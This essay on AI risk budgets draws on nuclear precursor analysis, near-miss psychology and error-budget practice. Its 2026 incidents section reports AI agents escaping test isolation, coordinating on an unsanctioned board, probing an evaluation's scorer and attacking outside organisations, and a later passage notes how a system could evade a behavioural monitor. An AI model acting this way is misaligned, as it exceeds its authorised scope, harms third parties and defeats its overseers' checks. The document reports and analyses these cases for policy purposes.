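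Nuclear regulators have estimated the danger in near misses for more than 40 years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in 1979 to find the events that came closest to severely damaging a reactor's core. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) recounts that the program began shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, though a review group had recommended it the year before.

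For each event, analysts calculate a conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event would have led to core damage if further things had gone wrong. According to an overview by the NRC (1999), they do this by mapping the failures that occurred onto the accident sequences in a risk model of the plant. Suppose a plant loses outside power while one of its two emergency generators is out of service. Both failures happened, so the analysts count them as certain. If the other generator has a 5 percent chance of failing, and operators have a 10 percent chance of not restoring power in time, the conditional probability is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 percent. (These percentages are invented.)

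The NRC counts an event as a precursor if this probability, or the increase in it that the event caused, is at least one in a million. At one in 1,000, the event is a significant precursor, so the generator example would qualify. Few events reach the lower threshold. In 2024, plants issued 165 event reports, of which NRC staff screened out 141 and analysed the remaining 24 as potential precursors (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

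In nuclear power, a few severe events account for most of the estimated risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the precursor program evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Only 262 had a probability of core damage above one in a million. Of those, 26 were above one in 1,000 and three were above one in ten, including a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. If each event is given the lowest probability in its category, the probabilities add up to about 0.36, with 0.30 coming from the three worst events. A regulator who deducted the same 1 percent from the budget for every AI near miss would ignore such differences in severity.

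The program also supports a limit on near misses themselves. In 1999, the NRC's strategic plan set a goal of no more than one significant precursor a year across the whole industry. In a later annual report, the NRC counted 149 precursors over a decade and dated the last significant one to 2002, when inspectors found several degraded conditions at the Davis-Besse plant. Officials can check this limit more easily than a limit on hazard, since they only have to count and analyse events that have happened.

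Even so, the estimates are uncertain. An NRC report on events in 1980 and 1981 calculates an industry-wide frequency of severe core damage and gives reasons it might be too low or too high. The National Academy of Engineering adds that the program mainly estimates the risk from all plants together over a period, not from a particular plant. An AI regulator with a similar method might know roughly how much of the national budget the industry had used without knowing how much each company had used.

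The harder problem for AI is building the accident model that the probability estimates depend on. Reactor analysts know which systems keep a core cool and can work out which further failures would have led to damage. Nobody has a comparable list of the steps between an AI agent breaking into a company's servers and humanity losing control. Unlike reactor equipment, a capable AI system might also look for ways around a safeguard.

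### Why near misses reassure people

Even with a good method, people who run or regulate an AI company may draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager. Some participants learned that the mission had succeeded, some that luck had prevented a failure, and some that it had failed. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating of the manager whose mission failed.

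The researchers then studied how near misses affect people's own choices. In the companion material, Dillon and Tinsley describe an experiment in which two groups saw the same data on failures, but only one also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Participants chose daily operations and had estimates of wheel damage available. In these studies, people who knew about near misses chose the riskier option more often.

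Part of that behaviour might be rational, since near misses can be evidence that safeguards work. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but people who reasoned this way would lower their estimate of the probability of failure, and participants felt safer without necessarily doing so. An assessor could therefore report an unchanged hazard after a near miss while managers in the same company feel safer and start taking more risk.

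Later work found the same effect for natural disasters. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) argue in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that information about earlier near misses can lead people to underestimate a hazard. Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that both risk professionals and the public took fewer precautions after near misses. One of its examples of a near miss is a house that survives a mudslide because of where the trees happen to stand.

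How people react to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios such as an oil rig in the path of a storm to study when near misses lead to complacency and when they lead to action. Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) quotes its finding that people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* distinguishes a "resilient" interpretation, that good work prevented the accident, from a "vulnerable" one, that luck did. It adds that most people find near misses reassuring until something bad happens.

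How people respond to a near miss also depends on personality. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 online respondents, that measures whether a person tends to see near misses as signs of resilience or vulnerability. Scores on the scale predicted how people responded to a disaster scenario. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) reports four other studies that linked riskier choices after near misses to base-rate neglect, in which people focus on the details of one event and give too little weight to how often similar cases end in failure.

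These experiments use hypothetical cases or simulated tasks, and none involves AI developers, but they still give a regulator good reason to write the rule for updating the account before any near miss happens. Investigators should also have to state which safeguards failed and what stopped the event, because otherwise people can mistake good luck for good engineering.

### Do survivors undercount catastrophes?

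*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that even an accurate history of disasters leads people to underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would kill everyone. Nobody can find such a catastrophe in their own past, and the paper calls this missing part of history the anthropic shadow.

In their simplest example, a supervolcano has a 50 percent chance of erupting in a given period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption. Imagine 100 planets like Earth. On 50 of them the volcano doesn't erupt, and people survive on 5 of the other 50. Only 5 of the 55 surviving planets, or 9 percent, therefore have an eruption in their past, although the true chance was 50 percent. The general formula for the undercount is

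η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q,

where P is the chance of the event and Q is the chance of surviving it. With these figures η is 0.55 / 0.1, or 5.5. As Q falls towards zero the undercount grows without limit, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history tells us nothing reliable about events that would certainly kill everyone.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this leaves out part of the evidence. Survivors do see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but their long survival is also evidence that the rate is low, because planets with frequent deadly eruptions seldom last. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so the observed frequency over a long enough record is a good guide to the true one.

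In the same set-up, suppose a planet has survived 11 periods with one eruption, and its inhabitants wonder whether the chance of an eruption per period is one in 11 or one in two. About 39 percent of planets would survive that long at the lower rate, but only 0.14 percent at the higher rate, so survival favours the lower rate by about 280 to one. Among surviving planets, exactly one eruption is about four times as likely at the higher rate, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Taken together, the evidence favours the lower rate by about 72 to one. Treating the eruption as one head in 11 tosses of a biased coin gives the same answer without considering survival.

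The remaining dispute is about how people should reason from their own existence. Thomas compares a person on Earth with a Martian who could have watched Earth die. He argues that both have essentially the same evidence about the volcano, so they should reach the same estimate. He expects some of the argument's assumptions to be controversial, especially those about cases where the number of people who ever live depends on chance.

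Other critics have reached similar conclusions. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, defends the simple use of historical frequencies, though its author admits a high chance of having missed something. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* applies another theory of observer evidence to the Cold War. Suppose nuclear risk was equally likely to be high, with a 1 percent chance of survival, or low, with a 90 percent chance. Survival then lowers the probability that the risk was high from 50 percent to 1.1 percent.

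The dispute matters less for an AI risk budget than the 5.5-fold figure suggests, because the undercount is large only for events that people rarely survive. In the earlier example, 99 percent of near misses stop short of catastrophe, so even the formula of Ćirković and colleagues gives an undercount of about 1 percent at most. Their paper also deals mainly with natural hazards, which have long geological records, whereas the record for advanced AI covers only a few years and weaker models.

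### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

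The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI's safeguards deserve little credit for the limited damage, because the isolation had failed and the company needed a week to identify the source.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the evaluations back to April. A regulator tracking the risk budget since then would have recorded the risk for those months as if the tests were contained, and would have had to correct several entries after the disclosure.

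Unlike the previous evidence, the UK's AI Security Institute's results come entirely from simulated tests. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a reason to deduct more from the risk budget for running the newer model, but not necessarily 4.6 times as much, because the testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards and an unrequested attack is still far from a catastrophe.

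No one has shown that any of these events came close to an irreversible loss of control. They count as near misses only because they reveal part of a path to one. The charge to the budget depends almost entirely on how likely assessors think the remaining steps were. If the Hugging Face attack had a one-in-1,000 chance of escalating into catastrophe, it used about 2 percent of a 5 percent budget. At one in 100, it used about a fifth, and at one in ten, it used twice the budget. Assessors can't use the number of agents or messages to determine which probability is right.

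Developers responded with pauses and new controls, but a risk account also needs revised estimates. Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, described the risk as "very low" in July and "low" in September. The cards cover different models, so the change might reflect greater capability as well as lessons from the incidents. A regulator also can't enter either term in a risk account, which needs numbers. If "very low" meant 0.1 percent a year and "low" meant 0.5 percent, a 5 percent budget would last 10 years instead of 51, but other readers could assign very different numbers to the same terms.

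### Why the account is hard to keep

Catastrophes are too rare and too final to be used to check the estimates. To show with 95 percent confidence that the hazard is no more than 0.26 percent a year, the level an even 5 percent budget allows, a regulator would need almost 1,200 years without a catastrophe, and the hazard would have to stay constant throughout.

Near misses are more frequent, but using them requires an estimate of how often they escalate. To show with the same confidence that no more than 1 percent do, the regulator would have to observe 299 near misses in a row without escalation, which would take about 600 years at 0.5 a year. Tests and simulations can provide more cases quickly, but someone then has to judge how closely they resemble real use.

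In practice, the account would rest on expert opinion, and experts disagree widely. The estimates Gan cites range from 5 to 75 percent, though they cover different periods and events. How a regulator combines such figures can matter as much as the figures themselves. Suppose half the assessors put the hazard at 0.1 percent a year and the other half at 10 percent. The ordinary average is about 5 percent, which would exhaust a 5 percent budget in a year. The geometric average, which gives equal weight to proportional differences, is 1 percent, which would make the same budget last five years.

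The AI Futures Project proposes an ordinary weighted average for its monthly ceiling, which gives a few worried assessors a lot of influence. If nine assessors say 0.1 percent and one says 10 percent, the average is 1.09 percent. A company could then cut its charge by more than nine tenths by getting the tenth assessor removed. A geometric average would reduce the incentive to do this, but it would give less weight to the possibility that the worried assessor is right.

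Companies would also benefit if fewer near misses came to light. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes research by the business professor Peter Madsen on two decades of anomalies in NASA's uncrewed flights. NASA was less likely to record near misses when its safety climate was weak, and reporting improved when leaders put safety ahead of other goals. A fall in reported near misses could therefore mean that a company has become safer or that its employees have stopped reporting them.

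Better monitoring causes the opposite error. If a company detects one near miss in three and then starts detecting all of them, its count triples although nothing has become more dangerous. Assessors should estimate the detection rate as well as the count, or companies will learn that looking for problems reduces their allowance. A regulator could also deduct more for a near miss that an outsider discovers than for one the company reports itself.

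### Tracking risk continuously

Banerjee and Raju (November 2026), in *CENTRY*, propose updating the estimates continuously instead of waiting for assessors to meet. Their monitor tracks an AI system's inputs from its environment and its responses, and uses them to infer how much risk comes from the AI system's data, hardware and models. It can then restrict whichever source seems responsible.

The monitor repeatedly predicts the AI system's next interaction and measures how surprising the actual one is, using the negative logarithm of the probability it had assigned. An interaction assigned a probability of 50 percent has a surprise of 0.69, and one assigned 1 percent has a surprise of 4.6. The monitor then checks for changes in the three sources of risk that could explain the surprise, and updates its probability estimates by Bayesian methods. Developers can train it on a database of past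 behaviour and its causes, including findings from incident investigations and audits. Reports of near misses could go into the same database.

Banerjee and Raju give each source its own risk budget and write the aim as

Pr[R(j) ≤ B(j) for every source j, at each of the next T steps] ≥ 1 − δ,

where R(j) is the risk from source j, B(j) is its limit, and δ is the chance of a violation that the regulator will tolerate. In the terms used here, B(j) is closer to a ceiling than a budget, since it caps the risk at each step and not the total.

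They also define risk as expected harm rather than the probability of catastrophe. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability, so a 1 percent chance of 1,000 units of harm counts the same as a certain loss of 10 units. A regulator whose budget covers only irreversible catastrophe would have to track that outcome separately, because many small harms could hide a change in its probability.

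Banerjee and Raju prove that the system can keep risk within its limits under stated assumptions, including that the monitor accurately estimates the chance of a violation and that the available restrictions can lower the risk. They acknowledge that the monitor never observes the true risk, and that behaviour alone may not reveal how much risk comes from each source. The paper supports the method with proofs and an illustrative example, which don't validate the estimates for real catastrophes, for which nobody has data.

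A monitor of this kind could help a regulator notice ordinary failures sooner, such as an agent that contacts servers outside its task. It would be least reliable against an AI system that behaves as expected until it has a chance to do something irreversible. Such a system would produce little surprise beforehand, and the account would show low, stable risk throughout.

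## What should happen when the budget is used up?

In the takeoff scenario, a company at full speed uses up a 5 percent budget in the seventh month, with about 96 percent of the hazard still ahead. A regulator could then stop all new development, and could also withdraw the models already in use. It could instead allow only work that lowers risk, borrow from the allowance for later years, or reset the limit. Companies would plan around whichever rule they expected, so the choice affects risk long before the budget runs out.

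### Stopping new development

A ban on new development ends step hazard, but state hazard continues because existing models keep running. By the model's formulas, running the company's current AI system carries a hazard of 0.0059 a month on the day the budget runs out. If nobody learns anything during the stop, society uses up an amount equal to the original budget in 0.0513 / 0.0059 months, or just under nine months.

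Safety research makes the existing model less dangerous over time. If the model's hazard starts at w a month and research lowers it at a continuous rate of m a month, a permanent stop adds w / m to cumulative hazard. The table uses the learning rates that Gan assumes.

| Use of computing power during the stop | Learning rate (m) | Hazard added by a permanent stop | Total probability, including the 5% already used |
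|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody learns anything | 0 | Unlimited | Approaches 100% |
| Everything serves customers | 0.043 | 0.138 | 17% |
| Safety research keeps its usual share | 0.086 | 0.069 | 11% |
| Safety research also gets the capability share | 0.186 | 0.032 | 8% |

Every row ends above 5 percent. To stay within the budget, the regulator has to order the stop early and reserve the rest of the budget for models that remain in use. Under the assumptions in the last row, the stop has to come in about month 4.6, when the company has used only 56 percent of the budget. The date depends on the 75 percent judgment and on a research productivity that nobody has measured, but the regulator needs some reserve whenever existing models carry any hazard.

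Under this rule, developers lose the income from better models, and people who would have benefited from those models have to wait. Existing customers lose little. They may gain, because the computing power used to train new models can serve them instead.

Companies could partly evade the ban. The AI Futures Project warns that during a customer-only pause, companies could prepare training data for later and their staff could keep making existing models cheaper to run. A company could also sell its model to an outside firm that uses it to generate training data and sells the data back. The group would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data, and would use auditors and whistleblowers to check compliance.

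### Withdrawing existing models

Withdrawing models reduces the hazard that a development ban leaves in place. In the scenario, the company could return to the model it had at the start of the takeoff period. With the safety knowledge gained since then, that model would have a hazard of 0.0013 a month, 78 percent less than the current model's.

Two proposals from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, differ on whether a halt should cover models in use. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher favour halting both the development and deployment of the most advanced systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would let people keep using existing AI.

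The more permissive plan works only if it starts early enough. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must stop development before anyone trains a system that could cause a catastrophe just by running. After that, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which requires more invasive monitoring. The same applies to AI that can do much of AI research, since it could find more efficient methods that offset limits on hardware. In the takeoff scenario, AI has already automated software engineering before the budget begins, so a ban on training alone would probably come too late.

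Withdrawing a model is much harder on customers, who may have built products or hospital systems around it. It also takes a tool away from people who repair software, while attackers may keep stolen copies. A company could evade the rule by running the model in secret or in another country. If the company has published the weights, which are the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, nobody can recall them.

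### Allowing only work that lowers risk

A complete stop would also block safety work that could reduce the remaining risk. A safety team may need to run a dangerous model to learn how to control it, which adds some hazard after the budget is used up. Suppose existing models would add another 0.069 of hazard, as they would at the usual rate of safety research. A project that adds 0.002 but removes a tenth of that hazard lowers the total by about 0.005, so forbidding it would increase the risk.

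The regulator could approve such work case by case, using the investment test described earlier. The remaining risk would come from existing models, the approved projects and mistakes in judging which projects help. Developers would pay for work that brings in little revenue.

They would also have a strong incentive to label capability research as safety research, so the publication rule described earlier would matter here too. The AI Futures Project considers a safety allowance desirable during a pause but says it makes the pause harder to enforce.

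### Borrowing and resetting

Borrowing from the next period's risk budget leaves the long-run total unchanged if officials then reduce that budget by the amount borrowed. Suppose a country has a 5 percent budget for each 20-year period and borrows a quarter of the next one. The first period's risk rises to 6.2 percent, the second's falls to 3.8 percent, and the total over 40 years is still 9.75 percent. If the next officials use their full 5 percent anyway, the total rises to 10.9 percent, and the budget has been partially reset.

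Borrowing from a later budget means that later citizens must either give up some AI development or accept more risk than they were promised. They may also inherit the model that the borrowed risk made possible. If nothing makes that model safer, a hazard of only 0.0002 a month adds up to 0.048 over 20 years, which is almost all of the next budget. Borrowing therefore makes most sense for work that ends quickly or lowers later hazard.

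A budget that officials can reset whenever it constrains developers doesn't limit total risk, as discussed earlier in relation to renewal. An outright reset requires nothing of developers and lets all the existing risks continue. Companies wouldn't need to evade the budget, because they could press for another reset.

### The rush before the limit

A firm stop when the budget reaches zero can encourage risk. Suppose three companies share a remaining allowance of 0.010, and each wants to do a training run that uses 0.005, so only two can go ahead. Each company has a reason to start before the others, even if a year of safety work would halve the risk of its run.

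Giving each company its own allowance removes that reason. But if unused allowances expire at the end of the period, companies will hurry to use them, so the regulator should let companies carry them over. A company may also want to enter the stop with the strongest possible model, since it can sell that model throughout the stop. In the scenario, a company stopped at its month-12 level carries three times as much state hazard during the stop as one stopped at its level in the month the budget runs out.

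The regulator could instead limit each month's spending to 5 percent of whatever remains. Half the budget would be left after 13.5 months, and the budget would never quite reach zero. But the monthly allowance would keep shrinking until it was smaller than the state hazard of the models in use. The regulator would then have to withdraw some of them, so companies would still face a sudden limit unless safety research had made the models much less dangerous.

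### When development resumes

After a stop, a company may also resume with much more computing power. As an earlier section described, this can make a pause worthwhile in Gan's model even if nobody learns anything from it.

Research speed in the model grows with the square root of computing power, so it doubles over a year in which computing power quadruples. If the company would have reached a milestone in month t₀ without a pause, it reaches it in month tₚ with one, where

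2^(tₚ/12) = 2^(t₀/12) + C, and C = 2^(z/12) × (2^(δ/12) − 1).

Here z is the month the pause begins and δ is its length in months. C is the research capacity the company gives up by pausing and has to make up later.

If the company pauses for 12 months at the start, C is 1. The final milestone, originally due in month 18, then requires 2.83 + 1 = 3.83, which the company reaches in month 23.2, so the year's pause delays the end by only about five months. The company resumes at twice its original speed, and at the end it still passes each capability level in 74 percent of the original time.

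This faster progress produces the 0.201 saving mentioned earlier. That is 29 percent of the 0.693 that comes from state hazard at full speed, and far more than the 0.028 that waiting adds. The pause still uses up a full year of the lead over rivals, because the first milestones after it arrive 12 months late.

The table applies the same formulas to later pauses. In every case safety research achieves nothing, and the probability without a pause is 75 percent.

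| Month when a 12-month pause begins | Hazard added while waiting | Hazard saved afterwards | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.201 | 70% |
| 6 | 0.062 | 0.242 | 70% |
| 12 | 0.212 | 0.267 | 74% |
| 15 | 0.616 | 0.246 | 83% |

Beyond the break-even point at month 12.8, running the current model for a year adds more hazard than faster progress saves.

If the company withdrew its current model and ran only its month-0 model during the pause that begins in month 15, waiting would add 0.028 instead of 0.616, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 69 percent. This assumes that the company can shut off the stronger model securely and later resume from the same capability level.

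The saving also depends on computing power continuing to grow during the pause. A company that can't develop new models might buy fewer chips. If its computing power didn't grow at all, a pause in which no one learned anything would only add state hazard.

Gan's calculation also leaves out the danger that fast catch-up may itself create. Suppose moving twice as fast makes each advance twice as dangerous, and the risk at full speed is still 75 percent. By the formulas above, catching up after a pause at the start would then add about 0.29 of step hazard. This is more than the 0.201 saved, and the pause would raise the risk from 75 to about 78 percent.

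The AI Futures Project shares this concern, especially for long international agreements. Countries could build up large amounts of computing power that they are barred from using for development, and a very fast takeoff could follow if the agreement collapsed. A rule for when the budget runs out should therefore set when the stop begins and also limit how fast companies may advance after it.

### Release freezes in software

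Software companies already have rules for what to do when an error budget is used up. An error budget is the amount of failure a company will tolerate from an online service over a set period. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) uses the example of a service that aims to answer 99.9 percent of requests correctly. If the service receives a million requests in four weeks, its budget is 1,000 errors.

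Once a service exceeds its budget, Thurgood's policy halts all changes and releases except security fixes and repairs for the most urgent problems. Changes cause roughly 70 percent of the service's outages, so a freeze removes a large source of new failures. If the service's own code pushed it over budget, the team must work on reliability. If a company-wide network fault was the cause, the team may keep working on new features during the freeze. The chief technology officer settles disputes about the budget calculation.

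Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* lets releases resume after a freeze once the service has recovered some of its budget or the month resets. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, explain that the monthly reset is flawed because a team that overspends on the first day may be frozen for the whole month, while one that overspends on day 28 may not have to stop at all.

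They recommend counting failures over the last 30 days instead, so that each one stops counting against the budget 30 days after it happened. They would end a freeze only once a fifth of the budget is available again, so that a small new failure doesn't restart it.

They also warn that if developers keep writing features during a freeze, the changes pile up and can cause failures after it ends. Google has seen unusually many failures in the week after a freeze. Teams can avoid a freeze by working more on reliability or paying for spare capacity. Managers may also have a "silver bullet," a limited right to release an important feature despite a freeze. Hilton and colleagues would treat every use as a failure that requires an investigation.

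Some teams keep releasing software after their error budget runs out. *Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) describes a service that is half unavailable for an hour because another team released faulty software. The outage uses 70 percent of the 30-day budget, and ordinary errors use up the rest. Because engineers have found and reversed the cause, their policy lets releases continue. It blocks releases only if the 30-day budget is gone and nobody knows why. If the 90-day budget also runs out, engineers ask senior executives for more staff.

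An AI regulator could copy the written exemptions, the named person who settles disputes and the investigation after every override, and it could keep a reserve before allowing work to resume. But it shouldn't let the budget refill as time passes, because a month without a catastrophe doesn't show that society is safe in the way that a month of normal service shows that a website is reliable again. The regulator would also have to estimate how much risk has been spent, whereas engineers can count errors that have already happened.

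### Refused queries and career radiation limits

Privacy budgets are closer to an AI budget because the loss is permanent. Differential privacy is a method for publishing statistics about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about one person in it. Under a limit of ε, one person's data can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. The ε values add up over queries, so ten queries at 0.1 each can use up to 1 in total, which allows a factor of about 2.72. When the total reaches the budget, the strict rule is to refuse further queries on those data.

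Refusing further queries works for a differential privacy budget because analysts can keep studying the answers they already have without causing further privacy loss under the formal definition. An AI model, by contrast, keeps adding hazard for as long as it operates. A data holder can also start a new budget by collecting data about other people, but a catastrophic AI risk budget covers all of humanity, so there is no other population to start again with.

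NASA's *Radiation Protection Technical Brief* (2023) requires an astronaut's total career dose from spaceflight to stay below 600 millisieverts, a unit that measures radiation's effect on the body. The limit is the same for all ages and both sexes, and a year on the ground doesn't restore any of it. Grounding astronauts who reach the limit stops them from adding to that dose, whereas a ban on new AI models would leave the risk from existing ones.

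The earlier standard limited the estimated risk itself. The National Academies' *Space Radiation and Astronaut Health* (2021) describes a cap of 3 percent on the risk of dying from cancer caused by radiation, which NASA applied at a 95 percent confidence level. This meant that NASA had to keep a high estimate of the risk below 3 percent, not only its best estimate. An AI regulator could do the same by declaring the budget exhausted when a high estimate of the risk reaches 5 percent, even if the average estimate is 2 percent. Better evidence could then narrow the uncertainty and restore some of the budget without any change to the limit.

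Under the old limit, a 211-day mission to the International Space Station would have used up a man's career radiation allowance, while 43 days would have used up a woman's (AIHA, 2021). The National Academies also considered a new standard necessary for longer missions. Behind the Black's *Study proposes new radiation standards in space* reports that the proposal raised the permitted exposure about threefold for a 35-year-old woman and by half for a 55-year-old man. Fairness may have been a good reason to change the rule, but the change also shows how planned activities can create pressure to raise a lifetime limit.

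A full voyage to Mars would exceed even the higher limit. Scientific American's *New Space Radiation Limits Needed for NASA Astronauts, Report Says* puts the dose at well over 1,000 millisieverts, so NASA would probably need waivers. When the article appeared, nobody had set out the process for granting them. One critic warned that a 35-year-old woman at the limit could have more than a 10 percent chance of dying within 15 to 20 years.

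The National Academies, in a report quoted by Behind the Black, asked NASA for a waiver procedure that is "judicious, transparent, and informed by ethics." They also warned against giving the impression that the standard already contains an exception. This problem would be harder for an AI budget, because an astronaut can agree to a dangerous mission, but a government that grants a waiver for AI exposes people in every country, most of whom have no say.

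### Pauses by AI developers

AI companies have paused work in 2026 after incidents or worrying tests, not because a numerical budget ran out. They decided for themselves when to resume.

In February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Stopping alone may achieve little, but the new position makes a pause least likely when competition is closest, which is when companies have the strongest reason to take risks.

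OpenAI paused some of its training in August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. These pauses delayed new capability but didn't remove the state hazard of models already in use.

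In September, OpenAI stopped more of its work after further incidents. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) reports that the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This pause also covered some use of its most capable models with outside tools, so it was closer to a temporary withdrawal than the August pause and would have reduced some state hazard.

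Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. Shelving a release limits public use, but the company may still run the model internally. OpenAI has also said that a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough, should come before a frontier training run. A regulator could require such a case before a company resumes work, but it would have to include an estimate of the hazard to show how much of a shared budget remains.

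These pauses show that a leading developer can stop valuable work at short notice. They are much weaker evidence that it would stay stopped for years, or that it would accept an outside decision that the budget is used up. It is also hard for outsiders to check whether a developer is "confident in additional safeguards". A budget rule would have to state in advance what evidence would allow work to resume, such as an outside estimate that the combined risk from the remaining models and the next training run fits within the reserve.

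### Stopping while rivals continue

If one company stops, the others can still spend the shared budget. Gan models three companies in the takeoff scenario, each choosing what share of its computing power goes to capability research. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys all three, but reaching the end of the takeoff earlier improves a company's chance of commercial leadership. A year's head start over two equal rivals raises that chance from 33 to 55 percent.

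Suppose one more month of delay would lower cumulative hazard by 0.03. Acting together, the three companies would accept the delay, since their threshold is a reduction of 0.0025. A single company would refuse, since its threshold is 0.083. It counts only its own share of the danger but keeps all the benefit of arriving sooner. In the version where full speed carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, the single company's threshold is about 0.017, so it would accept the delay too.

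This is why Gan expects a voluntary pledge on speed to fail. Under the best common rule in his model, companies slow down until another month of delay is worth only 0.0025. At that point, each would gain by speeding up again if the others did not. The table shows what happens if one company slows down and keeps its word. Without restraint, all three companies put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

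| Capability share of the company that slows down | Share its rivals then choose | Probability if one company slows down | Probability if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In the first row, one company almost stops capability research but achieves only 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would bring, because its rivals slow down only somewhat. The exact figures depend on how Gan models the prize for leadership, and he chose its strength so that racing companies would put half their computing power into capability research. The model also leaves out other effects of restraint, such as public pressure on rivals.

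An agreement that doesn't mention speed may not help much either. In September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development, so Gan concludes that it wouldn't slow the race.

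The accord's audits could still reduce risk if they led companies to do more safety work. In Gan's model, if every company put 25 percent of its computing power into safety research, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. But the companies would use some of the added safety to go faster, and would put all their remaining computing power into capability research. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4.1 percent. Gan doesn't model the audits, so these figures don't show how well the accord will work.

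The US lead over China would also limit how long a shared American rule could delay the takeoff. The 6 percent result in the table requires a 69-month takeoff. If the rule can delay the takeoff by only 12 months, the best version in Gan's model leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues think China would need only about six months to catch up, half the AI Futures Project's estimate. The AI Futures Project says the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. The stop would then depend on China's progress as well as on the budget.

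### An international halt

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China that could last for decades. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Members would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

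The agreement would also ban some research, because better methods need less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, so a developer could train it without monitoring. A single discovery can also save years. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold.

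Countries outside the agreement would face export controls, then sanctions and possibly stronger action to disrupt their projects. Members would verify the research ban through intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

They suggest several conditions for ending the halt. Researchers would need a record of solving alignment problems over several years, and experts would have to agree that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse, and any new development would have to take place in a globally monitored project. These conditions are much stricter than those for an OpenAI pause, which ends when the company itself is confident. They also require more than waiting, unlike a monthly reset.

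Neither proposal presents a halt as complete protection. Barnett and Scher say a halt would be difficult to implement, would slow the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will doesn't exist yet. They propose starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement in stages.

### Would a hard stop hold?

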